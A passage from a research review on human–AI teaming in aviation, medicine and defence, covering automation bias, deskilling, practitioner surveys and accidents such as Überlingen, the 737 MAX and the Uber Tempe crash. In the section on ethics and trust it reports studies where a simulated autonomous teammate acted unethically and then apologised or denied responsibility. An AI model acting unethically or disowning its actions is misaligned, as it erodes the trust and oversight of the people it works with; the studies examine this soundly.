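In the 2026 analysis, human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The finding is exploratory, but it suggests letting the detector search for conflicts while the controller deals with storms and emergencies, instead of having both judge every heading. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, conclude from earlier research that teams do best when people question AI recommendations. They cite clinical teams that outperformed both humans alone and AI alone when clinicians had learned to question the AI's outputs and the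 system supplied evidence for those outputs. The physicians in Pakistan had also learned to evaluate AI output critically, so training may not be enough without evidence they can check.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test.

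Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found that showing clinicians what had influenced a model's advice made little difference to their accuracy. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

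*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people in which a simulated AI system suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. A bigger reward for the right answer also made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

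These results differ mainly because some explanations make the answer easier to check than others. If a route marked through a maze crosses a wall, a person can see that at once. A highlighted X-ray shows which areas the model used, but the clinician still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found two studies in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into the clinicians' work.

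In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, which seems to contradict this. But if a system is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept everything it says will raise their average performance, even while making them more likely to accept its errors.

The words "aircraft converging" from the conflict detector would give the controller little to check. A map of the projected paths of every aircraft the detector had considered would be more useful, because the controller could see that the third aircraft was missing. The map would help only if the controller knew independently where the aircraft were.

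Telling people how reliable each answer is may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light would still be green if all the models made the same mistake.

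### Skill after routine use of AI

EASA's ethics objectives cover de-skilling, among other risks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) investigates whether it occurred in doctors who routinely used AI. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out polyps (growths in the bowel) during a colonoscopy, and doctors then used it on some days but not on others.

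The observational study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

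Critics doubted that lost skill was the cause. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the system arrived, so doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. The patients examined before and after could also have differed in ways the study did not measure, and three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

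Another figure from the study supports the critics. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before they started using it. Loss of skill could explain part of the drop, but a change in workload or patients could also have caused it. A randomised study that followed doctors with and without access to AI could separate these explanations.

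The cell-classification experiment offers firmer evidence of a related problem. After the AI support ended, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the images on which it had misled them, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had support. The warning had made little difference while the system was giving advice, but people who received it seem to have absorbed less of its bias. If people pick up a system's mistakes by working with it, they become less able to catch them. The task was artificial and brief, so the experiment cannot show whether years of professional experience would protect someone.

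### Trust after an AI teammate behaves unethically

Advice about an X-ray can be compared with a correct answer, but people overseeing a system's ethical conduct often have no such standard. Researchers have therefore mostly measured whether people trust the system less after it breaks an ethical rule.

In *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, carried out three simulated missions. The autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical in each mission and then apologised or denied responsibility. Teams with an unethical teammate had less trust in both it and the team as a whole, and neither the apology nor the denial restored that trust. The unethical actions did not lower the team's score, and the missions that included them were shorter.

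An organisation that measured only scores and speed would have rated the unethical teammate at least as highly as the ethical one. The people on the team noticed the violations, so a reporting channel could reveal what those measures miss.

Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. In their first study, people read about an AI teammate whose recommendations respected or violated ethical principles. Violations reduced both people's trust in the teammate and how ethical they thought it was, but which principle it violated affected only how ethical they thought it was. In the second study, people worked with a simulated teammate that violated ethical principles, then discussed it in focus groups. They trusted it less, but said they could still trust it to perform its tasks.

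That distinction is reasonable in a video game but risky in a rescue, where a crew might keep relying on a robot's navigation after the robot has ignored a patient's refusal of treatment. Its choice of route could reflect the same disregard. Neither study measured whether people who had lost trust then checked the system more closely or overrode it.

### Trust in a system that shares one's values

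When experts disagree about what is right, people may judge an AI system by whether it agrees with them. Summerville and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, using a mass-casualty scenario in which medics must decide whom to treat first. They compared decision-makers on six attributes that influence such choices. Participants trusted another decision-maker more when its attributes were closer to their own. A second study used a more realistic medical scenario and added two types of AI algorithm. Similarity again predicted trust, and it also predicted willingness to use the AI system.

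DARPA's In the Moment programme is pursuing the same idea. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes British trials in October 2025 in which the AI system either matched each participant's priorities or departed from them by design.

Trust of this kind is a weak sign that a system makes good decisions. Two medics with different priorities would trust different systems to treat the same casualties, whose own priorities might differ from both. A medic who shares the system's priorities is also less likely to notice when they lead to an unfair choice. An armed force that gave every medic a system matching their priorities could raise trust while removing much of the reason for having a second opinion. It would be safer to agree on the priorities openly beforehand and have someone with different views review the decisions.

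Advice from AI may also change how responsible people feel. In a 2026 experiment by Schelble and colleagues, people facing ethically hard decisions felt less stressed and less responsible when an AI system advised them than when a human did, although they expected the AI system to perform worse. But in the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants accepted more responsibility with an AI partner. The AI system had a different role there, since it shared the work and might have made the error itself. Someone who feels less responsible for a decision may also put less effort into checking the advice.

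### How many errors get through: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in version B the conflict detector prepares 10,000 headings a month and 1% of them are bad. The controller has ten seconds to object and catches 80% of the bad ones. The number that reach an aircraft is:

headings × error rate × share missed = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20

Suppose the employer halves the countdown to five seconds. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a widespread concern that time pressure makes people rely too heavily on AI, but doesn't measure the effect. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit, and people switched answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as giving people less time, and some of the switches were to the right answer. The table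 therefore compares three assumed effects of halving the countdown.

| Time to object | Assumption about the controller | Share caught | Bad headings that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Starting point | 80% | 20 |
| 5 seconds | Finds any error they are going to find within 5 seconds | 80% | 20 |
| 5 seconds | Is equally likely to spot a remaining error in each second | 55% | 45 |
| 5 seconds | Needs at least 6 seconds to check a heading | 0% | 100 |

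In the third row, the controller misses 44.7% of the bad headings in five seconds. Over ten seconds, the controller would miss 0.447 × 0.447, or 20%, which matches the starting point. Halving the time more than doubles the number of errors that get through. In the last row, version B is in effect version C. An employer could find out which row best fits its controllers by inserting known errors in a simulator and timing the controllers' objections.

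The controller will also object to some good headings. If the controller objects to 2% of the 9,900 good ones, that adds 198 mistaken objections to the 80 correct ones in the ten-second version. About 71% of all objections would then be mistaken, even though the controller catches most of the bad headings. A manager who looked only at that percentage might press controllers to object less, and more bad headings would get through.

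A more accurate detector could compensate for the lost time. If controllers had five seconds and caught 55% of errors, the detector's error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.45% to keep the number of missed errors at 20. If controllers became less careful because the detector was more reliable, and caught only 40%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.33%.

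## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

The people who will work with these systems may have to answer for the systems' mistakes, so researchers have asked them what they would accept. Surveys and interviews can show which arrangements practitioners consider unfair or unworkable before anyone builds them, but they are a poor guide to how well someone would notice that a system had given the wrong heading.

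### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

EASA sent a questionnaire to its AI community and publicised it online for aviation professionals who worked with AI or whose work AI affected. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) analyses the 231 valid responses. About 78% of respondents had more than ten years' experience, and 17% worked in regulation. The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, although the title gives the dates 2024/2025.

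Respondents volunteered, so the sample probably contains too many people with a strong interest in AI. Berlenga puts nearly 80% of respondents in a single group for technical areas of the industry, without counting the pilots or controllers. In each scenario, respondents had to imagine doing a particular job, so some must have judged work they had never done.

EASA invented all eight scenarios. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each one from 1 (lowest) to 7, but did not rate ethics separately. Berlenga averages the three ratings and calls the result the "ethics-based assessment". It was 4.4 across all scenarios, based on averages of 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust. The midpoint of the scale is 4, not 3.5 as Berlenga states, so respondents were only slightly more positive than neutral.

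The last column of the table gives the share of people answering the acceptance question who chose 1, 2 or 3.

| Scenario | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Average of the three | Did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a lone pilot's body for signs of overload | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 35% |
| Starting a go-around (breaking off a landing) automatically | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 34% |
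| Inspecting an aircraft's structure before an engineer signs it off | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.36 | 35% |
| Allocating airport gates, possibly favouring some airlines | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 24% |
| Planning crew rosters from personal data | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.56 | 38% |
| Checking radio calls, with more errors for some voices | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 29% |
| Taking over from a failed system after years of little practice | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 49% |
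| Teaming with a digital air traffic controller | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 4.71 | 20% |

These ratings are not directly comparable because the questions differed. "Trust" meant trust that the data would stay private in the pilot-monitoring scenario, and trust that the system would be at least as safe as manual flying in the go-around scenario. A low score for pilot monitoring could therefore reflect distrust of an employer more than distrust of the system. Some comments on pilot monitoring were about managers using the data against pilots or as an excuse to cut costs.

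Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one scenario. Berlenga's summary and EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a web page about the survey, both give the share as two thirds. Either figure is hard to interpret because it includes the loss-of-skill scenario, where a low acceptance rating meant that respondents did not feel ready to work without AI. It therefore counts respondents who gave a low rating only to that scenario, even though they had not rejected an AI system.

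### Teaming and loss of skill

The teaming scenario resembles version C of the air traffic example. In a control centre in 2035, a "Digital Executive" finds conflicts, carries out its solutions and talks to aircraft in synthetic speech, while a human planner coordinates the traffic entering and leaving the sector. Only 20% of respondents were unwilling to accept this, fewer than for any other scenario, and 58% were willing. 56% had at least a little trust that the system could ensure safety as well as a human controller.

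Oddly, more people rejected the system for allocating gates, where a mistake might mean a longer walk for passengers. This may be because the gate question was about letting AI decide "without human intervention", while the teaming question was only about using a system "teaming with you". More people might have refused if EASA had asked about letting the Digital Executive send headings that nobody could stop. EASA did state in the go-around question that the system would take over, and 34% rejected it even though the pilot could override the manoeuvre. Half accepted it, although the pilots' organisations want a pilot to start every action.

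EASA asked only people who rejected a scenario to give reasons. On teaming, they most often asked for human oversight, followed by clarity about who was responsible for what. One respondent described a moral crumple zone, fearing that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

In the loss-of-skill scenario, an AI system has managed the traffic for years. Controllers train in a simulator every three months but step in only about once a year. Then a cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controllers have to take over. Of those who answered, 53% were uncomfortable with their current skills for handling this, and 49% did not feel ready to work without the system.

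Berlenga concludes that aviation professionals are certain they would lose their skills without practice. The ratings alone cannot support this, because a maintenance engineer would not be ready to control traffic even if the control centre had never used AI. The comments are better evidence. People who rejected the scenario most often asked for regular manual practice, and some thought occasional training could not replace it. Their suggestions ranged from practising at least twice a year to doing half the work manually.

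During practice in live traffic, the centre would have to do without the system's help. The drop in adenoma detection among Polish endoscopists is a reason to take the concern seriously, but it does not show how much practice would be enough.

### Who should answer for the digital controller

EASA then told respondents that the Digital Executive had failed and two aircraft had come too close to each other. Nobody was hurt, but the centre had to investigate. Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

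| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| Air traffic service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| System's manufacturer | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| System's designer | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Authority that approved or oversaw it | 15.6% | 27.3% |

Few respondents named the planner, but respondents had been told that the system had failed, and the planner's job was to coordinate traffic with other sectors. In the crash experiments, too, people mostly blamed whoever they knew had made the mistake. The answers do not show whom respondents would blame if the cause were unclear.

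The service provider ranked first for both responsibility and accountability. Its lead on responsibility depended on EASA listing the system's manufacturer and designer separately, since together they received 38%, more than the provider. On accountability, the provider received 39%, compared with 28% for the manufacturer and designer combined.

Respondents chose the authority more often when asked who was accountable (27%) than when asked who was responsible (16%). They may have been distinguishing between causing the failure and having to answer for letting the system into service, but the questions defined neither word. Respondents could choose only one party, and some used the comments to propose sharing accountability among several. All but four of the 231 respondents wanted rules on accountability.

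The maintenance scenario illustrates what such rules could contain. A drone scans the aircraft, an AI system marks the structure green, amber or red, and an engineer has to sign that the aircraft is airworthy. One respondent was willing to certify that the automated check had taken place, but not that its result was right. The signature would then cover only what the engineer could know, and nobody would have vouched for the result unless the airline or the manufacturer signed for it.

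### What clinicians say

Respondents to surveys in medicine assign the human a much larger share of responsibility. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026), a Romanian survey, 77% held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis. Respondents could choose more than one party, and 50% named the developer and 28% the institution. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026), 38% of junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI. Another 48% wanted the clinician to share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both, and none held the developer alone responsible. The Sydney percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 29, so they are only a rough guide.

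The dental results probably differ from the aviation results more because of the questions than because of the professions. The dental survey was about AI-assisted diagnosis, where the clinician still decides, as the controller does in version A, whereas the Digital Executive acted by itself. In Liu and Li's experiment on legal decisions, the human's share similarly fell as the system took over more of the work.

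In interviews, clinicians sound less certain than these percentages suggest. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025) reports that most participants in the UK thought clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility, but many debated how far that responsibility should extend to developers or the healthcare organisation. In *Bridging perspectives* (2026), most health professionals and AI experts also left final responsibility with the professional. Some of the experts added that it could return to the developers if they had not made clear what the system was for. That condition would improve many accountability principles, because developers would have to state the system's purpose and hospitals could ask for that statement before buying.

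Uncertainty about liability can also affect whether clinicians use a system. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) found near-universal agreement that the lack of clear law made clinicians less willing to rely on AI recommendations. Whether such caution protects or harms patients depends on the quality of the advice.

Other doctors worry about the legal risk of rejecting the advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of psychiatric care, physicians were wary of this risk when their assessment differed from the system's. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) found the same concern in 3 of 20 interviews. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry is reasonable. Two participants in the interview study thought that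 AI tools could help by documenting the reasons for a decision. Such documentation would help a doctor who disagreed with the system only if it included the doctor's reasons as well as the system's.

*A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) found that developers and health professionals generally thought no single party could be held responsible. Most patients cared less about accountability than about who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress.

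### Military pilots and weapon operators

*The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about future autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing, and would feel responsible for its behaviour. Unethical acts at that stage might not reduce their trust in it, but once they thought it had matured, such acts probably would.

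Sparrow's comparison was with children who have already left home, while the pilots were imagining an earlier stage. Somebody has to decide when that stage ends, because a pilot could keep excusing the system's violations as immaturity if engineers updated it every few months. An air force would need to require reports of every violation, even those the pilot was inclined to excuse.

To regain trust in a mature teammate, the pilots would want to understand its processing and to hear that it was improving or planned to improve. But they doubted that they could understand how a machine processes information. Textor and colleagues found that neither apologies nor denials repaired trust in their simulated teammate. Their study did not test the pilots' suggestion, since a teammate can apologise without explaining its mistake or changing anything.

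The pilots were talking about teammates that did not yet exist, and researchers know even less about how people decide to launch an autonomous weapon. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications and found none that directly examined how operators in the field make this decision. Most covered the weapons' governance, design and development. They identified gaps concerning organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands.

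Published research does not show whether fatigue or pressure from a superior would lead an operator to launch a weapon when they should wait. This omission is serious because American and British policy both allow a person to exercise judgement before a weapon selects its target. Armed forces may have studied the decision to launch without publishing the results. Interviews might identify such pressures on operators, but researchers would need realistic exercises to measure their effect.

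### Concerns that the principles leave out

Practitioners ask for human oversight, transparency, reliable systems and clear accountability, which are also the main themes of the published principles. Some of EASA's respondents also wanted to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI, as Lyons and colleagues recommend.

Privacy seems to matter more to practitioners than to the people who write principles for them. Most of the texts compared earlier do not require it, but practitioners objected to the rostering system most often over its use of personal data. EASA wrote that scenario to raise the issue, so the result cannot show how privacy ranks against safety, but it does show that an employer can lose its staff's cooperation by introducing a safeguard. Version B would be safer if the countdown paused when the controller was busy. The employer could detect this by measuring brain activity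 or by checking whether the controller was talking on the radio. The radio check is less precise, but controllers are far more likely to accept it.

Respondents also thought that people who team with AI would need to learn to handle boredom, regulate their emotions and be assertive. Designers who follow a principle on mental workload may focus on preventing overload, but a controller in version C could spend hours with almost nothing to do. Several respondents worried about losing contact with human colleagues, whereas EASA's guidance warns against attachment to a machine.

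The main proposals' shared principles also don't cover the patients' question about who would help them. A hospital could answer it by naming a clinician who would contact and treat the patient as soon as anyone discovers an error, before investigators work out who was to blame.

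## Accidents and court cases in which responsibility was assigned

Accidents have led to official findings, criminal trials and awards of damages. These outcomes show who has been held responsible for harm, whereas surveys and experiments can only suggest whom people would blame. One of EASA's respondents feared being blamed for the automation's mistakes, and the outcomes also show how far that fear was justified.

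### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because an operator who had little control over it takes the blame and the technology still appears faultless. A company may shift the blame on purpose, but the way the system works and the way journalists report the failure can also shift it unintentionally.

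One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The operators had made it worse, but they were acting on misleading information from a badly designed control room.

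Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and turned off the stall warning. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

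Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before investigators have one.

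Elish wrote about mostly American public perceptions, not legal liability. An operator can be blamed in the newspapers and win in court, or the reverse. Operators do make mistakes, and someone is a moral crumple zone only if they get more of the blame than is justified by what they could have known and done.

### Two opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service. Both carried TCAS, equipment that warns a crew about nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

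TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn. The accident still resembles the air traffic example, because a controller and a machine tried to resolve the same conflict and neither had access to the other's decision. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last two minutes.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A warning system alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich and cannot get through |
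| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and says that the other aircraft is ahead to the right, when it is to the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
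| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller, Peter Nielsen, was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest. Maintenance on the radar system had switched off the visual warning of conflicts, and his screen did not show this. The main telephone lines were out of service. For the last five minutes he had been paying more attention to a delayed Airbus. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. He also could not see the TCAS advice, so he could not know that he was contradicting it.

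When TCAS issued a climb instruction, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot, who had no official role on the flight, questioned the descent again. But the crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

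The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advice. The systemic causes it named were the poor integration of TCAS into aviation and Skyguide's failure to keep the workstations staffed at night, including managers' tolerance of one controller working alone for years. German law bars the bureau from assigning blame, but Swissinfo headlined its news report *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. In February 2004, before that report appeared, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed Nielsen to death at Nielsen's home.

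Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. According to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022), a court convicted four of them in September 2007. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project received a suspended fine. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting. Skyguide settled with victims' families.

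The managers had tried to use the controllers as a moral crumple zone. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that they blamed the controllers' unprofessional conduct. The judge replied that none of the accused could excuse themselves "with the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster". DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) quotes him as saying that staffing the whole centre with one controller at night went against the principles of air safety. The court therefore assigned responsibility to the people who had set up the working conditions, but only five years after the collision, too late to affect how the bereaved and the public saw Nielsen.

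Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, partly because he had not known about the conditions in the control room. That decision is consistent with Porter and colleagues' requirement of foresight, but it could reward senior managers for not finding out about such conditions. An accountability principle can remove that reward by giving managers an explicit duty to find out how people actually work with the system.

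### When the rules give the machine priority

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even if a controller gave a different instruction. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, included this in its procedures. The Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the British version. Pilots must follow the advice at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports the advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

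Under the rule, the controller also stops being responsible for keeping an aircraft apart from the others affected as soon as that aircraft departs from its clearance to follow TCAS. The controller becomes responsible again only after acknowledging that the crew has returned to the clearance, or after acknowledging that the crew is returning to it and giving a new clearance that the crew accepts. Few principles in this field state so exactly when a person's responsibility stops and restarts.

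The pilot in command, however, remains responsible under another rule, the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3201 General*, for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including action based on TCAS. A pilot must therefore follow TCAS instructions and still answer for the result. The exception for danger gives the pilot some real choice, but perhaps only half a minute to use it.

Giving the machine priority makes sense here because the two units coordinate their advice, while a controller may not know what either crew has heard. The machine's fixed rules also let investigators work out what it should have advised. A learning conflict detector that sent headings would need similar evidence of reliability before a regulator told pilots to obey it over a controller. The rule releasing the controller from responsibility would be easier to apply to such a detector. In version C of the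 example, an employer could state in writing that the controller is not responsible for spacing between aircraft the detector is steering, and define when that responsibility returns.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an automated system was wrong and the crews needed to overrule it. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

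AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Indonesian investigators found the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees. The same fault had repeatedly pushed the nose down on the previous day's flight. That crew switched off the motor that moved the tail stabiliser and landed safely, but did not fully report the fault, so the next crew did not know about it. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

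The pilots could therefore have saved the aircraft by using a switch in front of them, but only if they had recognised the problem among several alarms. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and the investigators called the assumption incorrect. An employer who sets a countdown in version B without timing controllers in a simulator would make the same kind of assumption.

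The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), it treated Boeing as the catalyst of the disaster but found that other failures were also necessary. The official accounts of the second crash conflict. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the accident to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. Pilots had received some information about MCAS because of the first crash, so this argument is stronger than it would be for Lion Air. Even if the NTSB is right, Boeing is still responsible for a design in which one faulty sensor could put a crew in that position.

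Some of the blame did fall on the pilots. As late as 2026, a US appeals court wrote in passing that pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS had caused both crashes (Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026)). The court did not mention in that sentence that Boeing had failed to inform them. However, the pilots did not become a moral crumple zone in court, because the US criminal and civil cases concerned Boeing.

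In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government, not with causing any deaths. They alleged that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid a settlement and reformed its compliance program. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. Prosecutors made a new agreement in May 2025 that required no guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the case in November. The only individual to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, was acquitted in 2022.

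According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), the last agreement committed Boeing to spend $1.1 billion: $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $243.6 million, about a fifth of the total, as a fine. O'Connor said that the agreement failed "to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it. The appeals court left his decision in place on 31 March 2026. Chiem's *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026) reports that families asked all the judges of that court in April to review the ruling.

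Families did better in the civil courts, at least financially. Rosenblatt's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of Boeing 737 Max crash victim* describes a 2021 agreement in which Boeing admitted sole responsibility for the Ethiopian crash and most of the families gave up punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. The few trials have therefore been about how much Boeing should pay. Juries awarded more than $28 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million in May 2026. A third award, of $29 million, came in August 2026 (CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026)).

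After more than seven years, Naoise Connolly Ryan, the widow in that case, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). Liability made the company pay, but the settlements left little opportunity to question the people who had made the decisions about MCAS.

Überlingen and the 737 MAX are a reason not to rely on a simple principle of human control. Both crews could override the automation, but the Tupolev's crew did so when it was right and the Lion Air crew failed to do so when it was wrong. They lacked a clear rule about which source to trust and enough knowledge to understand why the automation was acting as it was. Crews would need both even more with a learning system, because its manufacturer may not be able to describe in a manual how it will behave.

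### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software used machine learning to recognise objects, which makes it closer to current AI systems. The car was driving itself while an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency.

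The NTSB published its final report in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking and programmed their own system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

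Within days, before investigators had examined the software, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish describes how news coverage turned towards Vasquez after the release of a video that showed her looking down.

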